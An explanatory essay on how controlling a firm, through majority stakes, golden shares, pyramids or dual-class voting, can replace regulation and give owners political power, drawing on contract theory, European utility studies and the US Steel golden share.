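# Ownership as a substitute for regulation: how control of firms becomes political control

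## What it means for ownership to replace regulation

Governments usually change what companies do by making rules for them. A parliament passes a law, or a regulator attaches a condition to a licence, and the company complies or pays a penalty. A government that controls a company can get the same result by directing its managers. Private owners can direct managers too. Control of a firm substitutes for regulation when an owner's decision settles something that would otherwise have needed a law or a regulator's order.

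*The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) ranks four ways of controlling business by how much power each gives the state: market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. For example, a society that wants honest disclosure when shares are sold to the public can trust sellers to guard their reputations, let cheated buyers sue, have an agency write and enforce disclosure rules, or have the state take over the selling. Each step towards state ownership reduces what the paper calls disorder (the harm private people do to one another, such as through fraud or monopoly pricing) and increases what it calls dictatorship (the harm the state and its agents do). Several of these tools can operate at once, so a state-owned firm may still answer to a regulator.

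### Ownership, control and power

Ownership is a bundle of rights in a firm. Cash-flow rights are the claim to a share of its profits or sale value. Control rights are the power to decide what the firm does, or to appoint the people who decide. Buyers usually get both, but they can care about one much more than the other. The Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* recounts a Reuters report that in July 2026 the US Commerce Department asked a battery company, Pure Lithium, for a 51% stake. The company offered 9.9%. Its lawyers wrote that the department was "fixed on 51%", and Pure Lithium refused. (Cato, a libertarian think tank, campaigns against such stakes.) A buyer who wanted only a share of the profits could have negotiated over any percentage, but a 51% stake is enough to win shareholder votes.

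A state can control a company without holding a majority of the votes. Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), the standard international guidance on the subject, a state controls a company if it holds most of the voting rights, can appoint most of the board or the chief executive, or can steer the main decisions by other means. A golden share, which carries a veto over named decisions, may be enough if the veto is broad. Influence through genuine regulation normally does not count as control.

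Regulation means binding rules set under public law for firms that someone else controls. These rules cannot cover every case because their drafters cannot foresee everything. *State Ownership* (Perotti, 2003) describes ownership as residual control, the right to decide whatever no law or contract has settled in advance.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Economic power is the ability to do so by controlling things other people need, such as money, jobs or access to customers. Political power is the ability to make or block decisions that bind the public, or to decide who holds office. A supermarket chain that dictates prices to farmers has economic power, and if it can also block a farm bill, it has political power too.

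Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people can make binding decisions and fewer others can stop them. This happens in degrees, and writers on AI often have extreme cases in mind. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs reserve "extreme" for cases where most people lose power and cannot meaningfully contest or reverse the loss. A government that silences one broadcaster does far less than this, but it still concentrates power a little if fewer people could have stopped the silencing than could have stopped a law.

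### A news app and its critic

Suppose a government wants the country's main news app to drop a weekly programme whose host keeps attacking the government. The country has an elected parliament, working courts and a media regulator that licenses news services.

A government that wants to restrain a broadcast host could pass a statute. A bill that named her would make its purpose obvious, so the ministry drafts a general ban, say on programmes that "undermine confidence in public institutions". But that ban also applies to programmes the government likes, and the host can trim her script just enough to comply.

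A licence condition is quicker and can be narrower, but the regulator needs a legal power to impose it and in most systems has to give reasons. A minister's dislike of someone will not survive an appeal as a reason, so somebody has to invent a better one and defend it.

If the government owns 60% of a broadcaster's shares, a minister's adviser can call the chair of the board and mention that a programme has become a problem. A shareholder usually has no right to give orders to the head of programming, but shareholders can elect and remove directors, so the chair has a reason to get the programme dropped. The company can then leave it out of the autumn schedule and cite audience figures.

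| | Statute | Licence condition | Shareholder's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Drafting, cabinet approval, committee, votes, publication, enforcement | Finding a legal power, consultation, written reasons, decision | A conversation with the chair; failing that, a vote to replace directors |
| Who can block it | Coalition partners, a second chamber, a constitutional court | The regulator's board, an appeal court | Directors willing to lose their seats |
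| Who learns of it | Everyone, before it binds anyone | The company, the firms consulted, anyone who reads the licence | The people on the call, unless one of them talks |
| Who can sue | The company, the host, other services that the ban catches | The company; perhaps the host | The host, if the company broke her contract; perhaps minority shareholders, if the company lost money |

The table somewhat overstates the checks on the statute and the licence, because it assumes a parliament that might refuse and a court whose rulings are obeyed. Where the ruling party holds every seat, the statute may pass in an afternoon, and the phone call's main remaining advantage is secrecy. The table also assumes a country that does little to protect newsrooms from their owners. In the EU, the host's lawyers could at least cite the European Media Freedom Act, which the European Commission describes as requiring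 member states to respect the editorial freedom of media companies and as fostering transparency in how heads of public broadcasters are appointed.

If the 60% stake were sold to a private investor who considered the host a bore, or a danger to the country, and he made the same call, viewers would lose the same programme. The host's legal position would be, if anything, worse, because constitutional guarantees of free speech mostly bind the state, and the investor could claim that choosing what to publish is his own press freedom. Even the European act, according to EUbusiness's summary, lets outlets choose whichever measures they consider appropriate to protect individual editorial decisions.

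On the other hand, the investor has no police and cannot stop her from starting again elsewhere. How much that helps depends on whether other apps reach her audience. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) makes the same point about AI services, arguing that concentrated power is most problematic where people cannot understand a decision, get it reviewed, negotiate terms or change provider. A cancelled programme is a nuisance when twenty apps compete for the audience, but when one app reaches most voters, the man who controls it decides who may address them.

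### The two directions

In the example, ownership replaces regulation in two ways. A state controls firms instead of making rules for them, and private owners make decisions that the public would expect a government to make.

The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in which the Trump administration had taken or announced a stake as of November 2026. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, calls the stakes bids for control, unlike the bailouts of the past. The count alone does not show that, because 22 of the deals were still only announcements, and even a closed deal may give the government only a warrant, a right to buy shares later. Officials' hopes for the stakes are better evidence. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40—Democrats Have Plans for It* quotes Doug Farrar, formerly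 of the Federal Trade Commission, on the government's growing holdings in the AI supply chain. He thinks they could become "an important point of leverage" for a president who wants to regulate the industry seriously. Using shares to achieve regulatory ends is, almost by definition, substituting ownership for regulation.

AI is also the standard modern example of private owners deciding public matters. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that private firms decide what frontier AI gets built, how quickly, with what safeguards and when it is released. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI companies already make geopolitical decisions that normally belong to states. Most product launches are ordinary business, however, and a company does not take over a government's role by choosing a release date. Owners are deciding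 a public matter when people outside the firm have to live with the result and have no say in it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats corporate and state concentration as distinct patterns with similar outcomes, which seems right for the app's viewers. But the remedies differ, because voters can remove a minister while a private owner stays until he sells. On the other hand, a government can regulate a private owner from outside, but would have to regulate itself if it owned the app. The OECD warns of friction within the state when regulators bring cases against companies the government controls.

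### Four neighbours of substitution

Lobbying leaves the decision with public officials. If the investor asks parliament for a law against the critic, parliament can refuse, but he can take her off the air without anyone's permission.

In regulatory capture, the regulator still makes rules, but it serves the firms it oversees. Djankov and colleagues describe regulators who help firms keep competitors out. A media regulator that denies licences to rival apps as a favour to the dominant one is an example. Capture and substitution can reinforce each other, because the owner's choice of programmes matters more when there are fewer rivals.

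Informal pressure is harder to separate from control through ownership. A minister with no shares at all can still ring the chair and hint at a tax audit. When President Trump pushed for Jensen Huang's return to the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, the board "worried about regulatory and legal risks" if it ignored him, according to a *Wall Street Journal* editorial quoted in The Week's *Is America still a capitalist country?* Huang returned, and in that account the reason was the board's fear of what the government might do as regulator and prosecutor, with shareholder votes playing no part. Real cases mix the two kinds of pressure, but one workable test is to ask what managers expect to happen if they refuse. If they expect to lose their jobs at the next shareholders' meeting, the government's power over them comes from ownership. If they expect an investigation or a cancelled contract, the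 government could have applied the same pressure without owning a share.

States also invest simply to make money. A public pension fund that holds 3% of the app, collects its dividends and leaves the voting to an asset manager has not replaced any regulation. The OECD accordingly does not class a company as state-owned merely because a government has an indirect holding of this kind. But such an investment can stop being purely financial, even if no shares are bought or sold, if a later minister takes back the votes and starts to use them.

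### The thesis, and what would count against it

The claim that control of firms can become political control rests on three premises.

1. Control rights reach further than rules. An owner can settle matters that no statute or licence anticipated.
2. Those who hold control rights can use them for political ends as well as for profit.
3. Such use meets fewer checks than passing a law or issuing a regulation would.

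If all three hold, whoever controls an important enough firm can make or block decisions that bind the public without going through the institutions meant to slow such decisions down. Any of the three could be false, and each could hold for ministers but not private owners, or vice versa.

Perotti raises an objection to premise 1. A state can change its laws, so it can shrink the private owner's territory whenever it likes, and defining ownership as whatever the rules leave over becomes, in his words, "a bit vacuous". On that view, a government with an obedient legislature gains no reach by buying the app. Evidence for the objection would include governments that got the same behaviour from private firms by rule as from their own firms by instruction, about as quickly and cheaply. It would also include ministers who held a majority and still failed to get their way. The OECD describes a chain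 that runs through management, board, ownership body, ministries, government and legislature, and an instruction can fail anywhere along it. On cost, *Regulating Public vs. Private Operators*, from the Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation, gives the premise some support, saying that direct control of a public enterprise may cost less than direct control of a private one. It also doubts that fines deter public enterprises, since the public ultimately pays them, so a state that gains direct control by buying a firm may make fines less effective.

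Premise 2 would be weaker if politically controlled firms behaved like comparable firms with other owners. High staffing alone is weak evidence for the premise. Perotti reports an estimate that American state entities typically employ 20–30% more people than their private counterparts, and he interprets overstaffing as a way for politicians to reward supporters. That may be right, but he also describes public monopolies that put little pressure on their employees, and payrolls would look the same in either case. The timing of hiring is better evidence, because a rise before elections is hard to explain by laziness. For private owners, evidence against the premise would be news outlets whose coverage doesn't change after a politically active buyer takes over, or buyers who slant the coverage, lose their audience and give up.

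On premise 3, Perotti thinks the most neglected benefit of privatisation is public scrutiny. Once a firm is privatised, politicians who want something from it have to act at arm's length or through explicit legislation, where citizens can see what they are after. The premise would fail if owners' instructions were about as visible and as easy to contest as laws. The OECD would like them to be, and asks states to keep accurate records of what the ownership body tells a company and to publish the areas in which that body may give instructions. Its guidelines are not binding, and it concedes that implementation varies considerably between countries, so the place to look for counterexamples is in the countries that follow them.

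Private owners may be the weaker case for premise 3. *From Government to Regulatory Governance* argues that citizens find it harder to constrain political abuse than governments find it to regulate private firms, which would mean that a private owner faces a check that a minister escapes. But that check works only while the government is willing to regulate the owner, and most governments are especially reluctant to antagonize the owner of the country's main news app.

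## Why an owner can order what a rule cannot specify

Premise 1, that control rights reach further than rules, comes from the economics of contracts. A contract is incomplete if it leaves some future situation unsettled. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because their drafters, like the drafters of laws, cannot foresee everything, and writing down even the situations they do foresee takes time and legal work. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) divide the rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract assigns by name, and residual rights, which are all the others and belong to the owner.

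Grossman and Hart's example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then learns something that makes a second run profitable. The contract has no clause about second runs, so the owner of the press decides whether to print one. A publisher who owned the press could order the run, but as a customer he has to ask, and the printer can name a price.

Grossman and Hart assume that the publisher and the printer can bargain freely once the question of a second print run comes up, so the run happens whichever of them is the owner, as long as it is worth more than it costs. Ownership changes who gets the money, which affects what people do beforehand. A publisher who expects the printer to overcharge him for second runs will put less work into books that might need one.

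Companies would have reason to buy all their suppliers if a buyer could commit to leaving the old owner in charge on the old terms and stepping in only when that helped. Grossman and Hart argue that the buyer cannot make this commitment. Residual rights are powers that nobody managed to list in advance, so nobody can list them in an enforceable promise either. Governments have the same difficulty. A government that buys the news app can make an enforceable promise never to pick the host's guests, but it cannot list everything else it will leave alone.

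Grossman and Hart assume that buying a company gives the buyer no new information about it, because any audit he can order of a subsidiary was also possible while it was an independent supplier. On that assumption, a minister who cannot tell whether a company's cost estimates are honest will still be unable to tell after nationalising it. They allow an exception where the right to audit is itself a residual right.

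In a 1990 sequel, Hart and John Moore defined ownership as the power to keep others from using an asset. This power gives the owner influence over people who need the asset. Printers who cannot work without the presses have a reason to please whoever could lock them out, even when their contracts do not require it.

### Gaps in the law

*From Government to Regulatory Governance* uses the term "incomplete legislation" for gaps in statutes and "private commitment problem" for regulators' difficulty in controlling important decisions by private owners. Its example is Russian banking. Before the 1998 crash, most of Russia's large private banks moved their capital abroad while their debts piled up at home. Depositors lost heavily, and most retail savers ended up at the state-owned savings bank because they could not rely on rules to restrain private owners.

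Perotti's objection that a state can close such gaps with another law matters less where legislation is slow. If a government needs eighteen months and a coalition partner to pass a law, owning the firm gives it much more control, because the owner can decide what the firm does until the law passes. Perotti grants that there is some truth in the idea of ownership as residual control, because when a government lifts a rule, the owner regains the freedom the rule took away.

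### When ownership would make no difference

In 1987 the economists David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz worked out when it would not matter whether the state or a private company ran a service. In their argument, the government auctions the right to run the service. Suppose it knows what each level of water supply is worth to the public. Before the auction, it promises to pay the winner exactly that amount for the level it supplies.

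The winning bidder keeps the payments minus his costs, so he expands supply until one more litre would cost more than it is worth. A well-meaning public manager would stop at the same point. Competition pushes the bids up to the full profit, which the treasury collects in advance. The public therefore gets the same water and the same money under the private owner as under the public manager.

| What the auction needs | What happens without it |
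|---|---|
| A government that knows what it wants and can write it down for every situation | Somebody has to decide the rest later, and the owner does |
| Results that a court can measure | The operator saves money on whatever nobody measures |
| Several bidders with the same information and no fear of risk | The operator keeps part of the profit, or charges extra for bearing the risk |
| Payment promises that hold after the operator has built the pipes | Investors expect the government to cut the payments later, so they build too little or stay away |

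A shortage of good bidders mainly costs the treasury money, but the other failures make control valuable. Perotti reports that Sappington and Stiglitz thought a government unsure of its goals, or likely to change them, might want direct control to avoid renegotiating with a private party each time. This is a legitimate reason to want 51% of a company, but it is hard to distinguish from less legitimate ones, because a minister who wants control for any purpose can say that his goals are still developing.

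A state may end up as an owner because it has too much power for investors to trust it as a regulator. If investors fear that the government will break its payment promises once they have built a waterworks, they won't build one, and the state has to. *From Government to Regulatory Governance* cites evidence that fits this, including findings that the public sector is smaller where institutions curb arbitrary policy changes, and that governments own more of the banks where property rights are poorly defined.

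### Prisons and cheap guards

Hart returned to the subject in 1997 with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in a model where the state is the customer. In Perotti's account, a government needs a basic service. It can own the buildings and equipment and employ people to provide the service, or it can hire a contractor who owns the assets. Whoever runs the service can put effort into improving quality, or into cutting costs in ways that also lower quality. No contract can specify either kind of change in advance, and each needs the asset owner's approval.

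A contractor who owns the assets can approve his own cost cuts and keep the savings. A public manager needs the government's approval and gets only part of the benefit, so he tries fewer changes.

One application of the model is to prisons. A contract can fix the number of guards on a shift, but it can hardly fix how well they judge when a quarrel is about to turn violent, and a contractor saves money by hiring less experienced guards. In the model, private provision is better when cost-cutting does little damage to quality and public employees have weak reasons to innovate, while public provision is better when the damage is serious. Perotti notes, however, that a contractor who wants more business has a reputation to protect.

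In this model, the government wants what is good for the public, but a politician with other aims can use the power to approve or refuse each change just as effectively. An official can refuse a cost cut because it would endanger inmates or because it would close a prison in his constituency, and the contract does not cover either reason.

### What an order costs the politician

In 1994, Shleifer and Vishny modelled how politicians of this second kind bargain with managers. Perotti draws on their work in interpreting overstaffing as a reward for supporters.

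A simplified illustration with invented numbers shows how the bargaining depends on who holds which rights. A company wants to close a loss-making plant in a politician's constituency. Keeping it open is worth B to him and costs the company C. The state owns a share a of the profits, so it loses a × C in dividends. The politician does care about public money, but less than about his own benefit: he counts each unit of it at k, which is less than one. If he controls the decision, he keeps the plant open when

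B > k × a × C.

Let B = 4, C = 10 and k = 0.3.

| | Who bears the cost of 10 | Cost as the politician counts it | If B = 4 | If B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm that he must compensate in full | Taxpayers, through a subsidy | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Plant stays open | Plant closes |
| Full state ownership (a = 1) | Taxpayers, through lost profits | 0.3 × 1 × 10 = 3 | Plant stays open | Plant closes |
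| Veto over closures, no claim to profits (a = 0) | Private shareholders | 0.3 × 0 × 10 = 0 | Plant stays open | Plant stays open |

Full state ownership is no cheaper for him than paying a private firm, because taxpayers lose 10 in both cases and he minds that loss equally. This is a small-scale example of the irrelevance result. The veto costs him nothing because other people pay for it, so he will use it for any benefit above zero.

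The pattern holds for any state stake a. Without control, he has to compensate the other shareholders and also loses the state's own dividends, which together cost him k × C whatever the stake. With control, he loses only the dividends, which cost him k × a × C. Control therefore saves him k × (1 − a) × C, because the other shareholders bear their share of the loss without compensation. The order costs him about 1.5 at a 51% stake and 0.3 at a 10% stake with control. Control without cash-flow rights costs him the least to use for politics, and several governments have held such control through golden shares.

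The table seems to contradict the usual claim that privatisation makes political orders more expensive, but only because it uses the same k throughout. A subsidy appears in the budget, where opponents can find it, while a state firm's missing profit may pass for bad luck. Suppose the politician counts subsidies at 0.5 and lost profits at 0.3. The subsidy of 10 needed to keep the private plant open then counts as a loss of 5 to him, more than the 4 he would gain, so the private plant closes while the state plant stays open. A private owner may also hold out for more than his costs, as the printer does. With k back at 0.3, the politician would spend up to 13.3 of public money on an order worth 4 to him, and an owner who knows this has no reason to settle for 10. Perotti describes the same mechanism in work by Shleifer, Vishny and Maxim Boycko, in which concentrated private ownership makes surplus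 jobs so expensive to subsidise that the government gives up and the firm restructures.

Bribes undo much of the veto's effect. Suppose shareholders lose 10 if the plant stays open, while keeping it open is worth only 4 to the politician. They would rather pay him 5 to let it close, and he would rather accept, so the jobs are lost despite the veto.

The illustration also leaves out how the politician got his control. Investors who expect a veto will pay less for the shares when the state sells them, so the treasury loses some revenue. But it takes that loss at the sale, before any politician uses the veto and possibly under a different government.

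Cash-flow rights make a politician more careful with the firm's money, but also more willing to give orders that help the firm at its customers' expense. If a higher electricity tariff adds 10 to profits, a politician who controls a fully state-owned utility counts that as a gain of 3, while one who has only a veto counts it as nothing.

### From instructions to regulators in Europe

For decades after the nationalisations that followed the Second World War, European governments ran their electricity, telephone and water companies. *Reluctant Regulation* (Bortolotti, Cambini and Rondi, 2012) describes these utilities as an arm of the government. Ministers set their tariffs, quality standards and investment, and told them to keep prices low and absorb unemployment. Because governments could give these orders, they had little need for a separate regulator.

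That changed in the 1980s in Britain and in the 1990s elsewhere. Governments sold shares and set up independent regulators to decide on prices, quality and access to networks. In 1994 the political scientist Giandomenico Majone called this the rise of the regulatory state. Britain had a telecoms regulator in 1984, when it had raised only about 3% of its eventual proceeds from telecoms privatisation, so the rules were mostly in place before the owners changed. Italy's energy regulator dates from 1995 and France's from 2000. Germany, by contrast, set up its energy regulator in 2006, after selling its shares in energy companies.

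This was partly substitution in reverse, with governments writing down as rules what they used to tell managers. But EU directives also required the regulators, while the European Commission left ownership to national governments. *From Government to Regulatory Governance* attributes many of the sales partly to the budget criteria that countries had to meet under the Maastricht Treaty.

Governments often kept their shares. At the end of 2005, the French state still controlled 87% of Electricité de France and 80% of Gaz de France. Bortolotti and colleagues studied what happens when a state owns part of a company and has supposedly handed its regulation to an independent regulator.

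The study followed 88 listed utilities and transport operators in the EU from 1994 to 2005. For each company and year, it recorded the government's share of the control rights, whether an independent regulator was in place, and the market-to-book ratio, which compares a company's stock market value with the value in its accounts. The average ratio was 1.39. The study then estimated how the ratio moved with state control before and after a regulator was in place, allowing for fixed differences between companies and events that affected all companies in a given year.

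Across all 88 companies, a larger state stake went with a lower valuation where there was no independent regulator. Where there was one, the relation was slightly positive. The table shows how much more a move from no state control to complete state control adds to the ratio with an independent regulator than without one. For a stake ten percentage points larger, the difference is a tenth of that figure.

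| Companies | Number | Estimated shift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 0.377 | 0.195 |
| Energy and telecoms | 57 | 0.996 | 0.487 |
| Energy and telecoms, weak checks on government | 50 | 0.726 | 0.250 |
| Energy and telecoms, strong checks on government | 22 | −1.443 | 0.549 |
| Energy and telecoms, less proportional elections | 38 | 0.942 | 0.344 |
| Energy and telecoms, more proportional elections | 26 | 0.230 | 0.326 |

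(Some companies appear in two groups, because their country's score changed during the period.)

Bortolotti and colleagues argue that the state's shares still matter under independent regulation because of what they call reluctant regulation. The government creates a formally independent regulator, then presses it to favour the company the government partly owns, for example through higher tariffs or barriers to competitors. The treasury and private shareholders receive larger dividends, and consumers pay for them. Their main evidence is that the effect appears in countries where few people in the political system can veto a government's decisions, with Greece, Portugal, Spain and Italy scoring lowest on average. If state-controlled companies were simply better managed, the number of people with a veto should not matter.

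The estimates are less reliable than the paper's conclusion suggests. The paper marks the estimate for all 88 companies as significant at the 1% level, but the reported standard error makes it significant only at the 10% level. The large negative estimate for countries with strong checks comes from 93 observations, and it shrinks to almost zero when the sample includes water and transport companies. When the paper measures ownership by whether the state controls at least 30%, not by the size of its stake, the basic estimate for energy and telecoms companies falls to 0.046, about a third of its standard error.

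They also try to account for the possibility that governments keep shares in the companies they expect to do well, by predicting state stakes and regulators from political conditions. This produces estimates above 2. The approach is valid only if checks and balances affect a company's value solely through the state's stake and the regulator. Their statistical tests do not reject this assumption, but investors have many other reasons to prefer countries where government power is limited.

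Market value is also an indirect measure, since it reflects what investors expect regulators to do. Edwards and Waverman, as summarised by Bortolotti and colleagues, provide more direct evidence. They studied the former telephone monopolies of 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003 and found that public ownership raised the companies' wholesale rates, but less so where the regulator was more independent. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that state shareholders bent regulation in favour of their own companies. This complicates the idea that ownership substitutes for regulation, because owning a firm can change how the state regulates it.

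### The charge that the theory lacks evidence

McGaughey (2025), in *Is Public Ownership or Privatisation Better?*, a working paper from Cambridge's Centre for Business Research, dismisses the residual-control argument of Hart and his co-authors as "evidence-free assertions" that misrepresent the law. He has four complaints:

- Private contractors have employees too, and by default those employees have no more reason to innovate than public ones.
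- A public employer can give its staff the same authority, incentives and security by contract.
- Many of a contractor's shares are in the hands of asset managers, who vote with other people's money and do not receive the residual profit themselves.
- A government that answers to voters has more reason to improve a service than a private monopoly has.

These are good arguments against assuming that private firms run services better. But McGaughey overstates the position of Hart and his colleagues when he says they believe private contractors "invariably" cut costs and innovate more. In a passage he quotes from their 1997 paper, they argue for public provision where cost-cutting seriously harms quality.

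Premise 1 requires only the much weaker claim that whoever controls a firm decides what the rules leave open, and none of the four complaints contradicts this. The complaint about asset managers supports a distinction that matters here, between control rights and cash-flow rights, because it describes people who hold the first without the second. Grossman and Hart treated ownership and control as the same thing and gave each manager in their model the full return from his firm, but McGaughey is right that real companies are not like that.

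His own evidence compares prices and service quality across countries in water, rail, electricity and telecoms. He finds that public ownership is common in rich democracies and usually goes with better results. For example, water service in the UK is private except in Scotland and Northern Ireland. UK customers pay more than those in nearly all the other countries, yet bathing water, which he uses as an indicator of sewer quality, is worse. But the comparisons do not adjust for income or geography, and he himself calls them "static snapshots". They cannot show whether ownership caused the results, let alone whether governments got them by giving instructions.

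He has more of a point about the evidence for the mechanism itself. Shleifer claimed in 1998 that empirical studies had confirmed the case for private ownership, and reviews of privatisation mostly find that firms perform better after it. But the improvement could come from competition, harder budgets or new managers, none of which requires an owner to be able to order what a rule cannot specify. The utilities study does not test whether owners have this power either.

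McGaughey comes close to the residual-control argument when he writes that rules can only set outer limits on a private monopoly, such as a maximum price or a minimum standard. His best example of what public ownership can do beyond such limits is Ørsted, formerly Dong Energy, which went from 10% to 90% renewable production in 12 years. He thinks this was possible largely because the Danish government still held a majority of the shares. If he is right, Denmark achieved through ownership something that regulation had not achieved elsewhere. But he does not compare Ørsted with a private utility under the same Danish energy policy, so the majority stake may have mattered less than he thinks.

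## How control is held with few shares or none

Owning a majority of the shares, as the Danish government did in Ørsted, is the simplest way to control a company and usually the most expensive. A small stake, or a contract with no stake at all, can give much of the same control, but usually not the power to make the company do something new. A majority shareholder can have a wind farm built, while someone with only a veto can stop the company from selling one. A minister with neither can only make requests, but managers pay close attention to those requests if the minister buys half their output.

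The table lists ten instruments, roughly from strongest to weakest. To "order" something means to get it done over the managers' objections, if necessary by replacing directors until the board agrees. Company law and charters differ, so the entries describe the usual case.

| Instrument | Can order | Can only block | Can only ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Almost anything legal | Nothing; he can order instead | Whatever needs a regulator's or lender's consent |
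| Majority stake | The choice of directors, and through them strategy, dividends and the chief executive | Charter changes that need two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes | Favours at the other shareholders' expense |
| Blocking minority | Nothing | Charter changes, and often mergers | Everything else |
| Golden share | Nothing | The decisions that its terms name | Everything else |
| Board seat | Nothing; it is one vote among many | Nothing, unless the board must be unanimous | Anything, with a good view of the board's papers |
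| Voting agreement | Whatever the combined votes can order | Whatever the combined votes can block | Anything the agreement leaves out |
| Non-voting stake | Nothing | Changes to the rights of its own class of shares | Everything else |
| Revenue share | Payment, and perhaps an audit of sales | Nothing | Everything else |
| Loan terms | Repayment, early if the company breaks the terms | What the terms forbid, such as new debt or asset sales | A change of strategy |
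| State as customer or licensor | What the contract or licence requires | Business that needs the contract or licence | Everything else |

Full ownership differs from a majority stake mainly because there are no other shareholders to object. If a state that owns 51% of an electricity company makes it sell power below cost before an election, the holders of the other 49% may be able to sue.

A voting agreement can add to a shareholder's power or reduce it. Three shareholders who each hold 17% of the votes have a majority if they agree to vote together. But if a shareholder promises to vote as the board recommends, the board in effect controls those votes.

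A revenue share gives its holder income but no control, and little reason to care about costs. A ministry that takes 5% of the news app's revenue receives the same amount whether the app is run efficiently or wastefully, as long as sales stay the same.

A lender's power over a company depends on the borrower's finances. While the company pays on time, the lender can enforce only the promises in the loan agreement. After a missed payment, the lender can usually demand full repayment at once, and a company that cannot pay will follow the lender's advice about who should run it.

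Dependence on the state comes last in the table because it gives officials no right over the company's own decisions, but in practice it can give them more control than most of the other methods listed. For example, a defence supplier whose only customer is the state may treat informal pressure from a minister as an order.

### Votes without profits

Where a charter change needs three-quarters of the votes, a holder of just over 25% can block it. The real thresholds are often lower, because many shareholders never vote. If holders of 70% of the shares vote, just over 35% of all shares is a majority and just over 17.5% can block a charter change.

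Someone who wants a true majority without paying for one can build a pyramid. Suppose an investor buys 51% of a holding company, whose only asset is 51% of a second holding company, whose only asset is 51% of the news app. He chooses the first board, which chooses the second, which chooses the app's. When the app pays out 100 in profit, the second company receives 51, the first receives 26, and he receives 13.3:

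0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.133

He therefore controls the app with a claim to 13.3% of its profits, and a fourth layer would cut that claim to 6.8%. Ordering the loss-making plant to stay open cost the politician about 1.5 when he held a 51% stake. The same order would cost him 0.4 if he controlled the plant through this pyramid.

Unequal voting rights have the same effect in a single company. Let a founder hold all the shares that carry ten votes each, and let these make up a fraction s of the total. Everyone else has one vote per share. The founder has a majority when

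10s > 1 − s, which means s > 1/11.

If an investor's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the investor can hold a majority of the votes with just over 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1%. With twenty votes per share, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 4.8%. The investor could also use ten-vote shares to control a company that controls a second, which controls a third. If each stake were just over 1/11, the investor would control the third company with a claim to less than 0.1% of its profits. Some of the leading AI companies have share classes with unequal votes.

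In both methods, the controller still wins shareholder votes. A government can also have power at a company without enough votes to win. Chinese state bodies have influence at some internet companies where they hold only 1% of the shares, and the US government has a veto at U.S. Steel through a single share that pays nothing.

### The terms at U.S. Steel

Nippon Steel, a Japanese steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025 on national security grounds. President Trump's June 2025 order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (White House, 2025), kept the prohibition unless the companies signed a national security agreement, and the golden share was part of the deal. The government obtained the share and lasting rights over the company without a purchase, by permitting a foreign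 takeover it had the power to forbid.

Trump said that the share "gives you total control", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says US Government Will Get ‘Golden Share’ in US Steel* (2025). Its terms are narrower than that. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, list most of the vetoes, and S&P Global (2025) adds details from the company's charter. Without the government's consent, U.S. Steel may not:

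- cut the roughly $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest by 2028;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad;
- move production or jobs out of the United States;
- make a significant acquisition of an American competitor;
- make major changes to where it gets its raw materials and steel;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or any other plant before 18 June 2035, although it may idle a plant temporarily.

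A CNBC report carried by Newsio (2025) adds cuts to employees' base salaries through 2030. Spot prices, the prices of steel sold outside long-term contracts, also may not average less than 85% of a market index over any six months. This floor is ordinary price regulation, except that it applies to one company. An analyst at S&P Global thought it would change little, because U.S. Steel sells much of its output at fixed prices or prices tied to an index.

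The share pays no dividend, and the government cannot sell it. Its only other voting right is to appoint and remove one director. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. Friedman and colleagues call this director independent, which presumably means independent of Nippon, not of the government. Trump also named William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the vetoes for him.

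While Trump is president, the consent has to come from him or his designee. At other times it comes from the Treasury and Commerce departments. David McCall, then president of the United Steelworkers union, said that Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who used to work on the government's reviews of foreign takeovers, told S&P Global that the president's direct role was unique but might not matter, since the agencies answer to him anyway.

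Another former official, David Plotinsky, said the arrangement was in many ways similar to what such reviews often produce. Earlier agreements had also kept operations in the country and put government-approved directors on boards. If he is right, the government could have obtained most of these protections by contract, but the share adds a stronger remedy. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* quotes a charter clause that voids anything the company does without a required consent. A company may break a contract and accept the penalty, but it gains nothing from a plant sale that has no legal effect.

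### Who kept Granite City running

In September 2025, less than three months after the deal closed, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City. The plant had made no steel of its own since 2023, when the company idled the plant's last working blast furnace. The company promised not to lay off any of the roughly 800 workers or cut their pay. On 19 September it reversed the decision to stop processing slabs and said it had "found a solution", but did not describe it.

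The White House said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had delivered the message, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). U.S. Steel would not discuss the claim. Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report and described the power as used rather than threatened.

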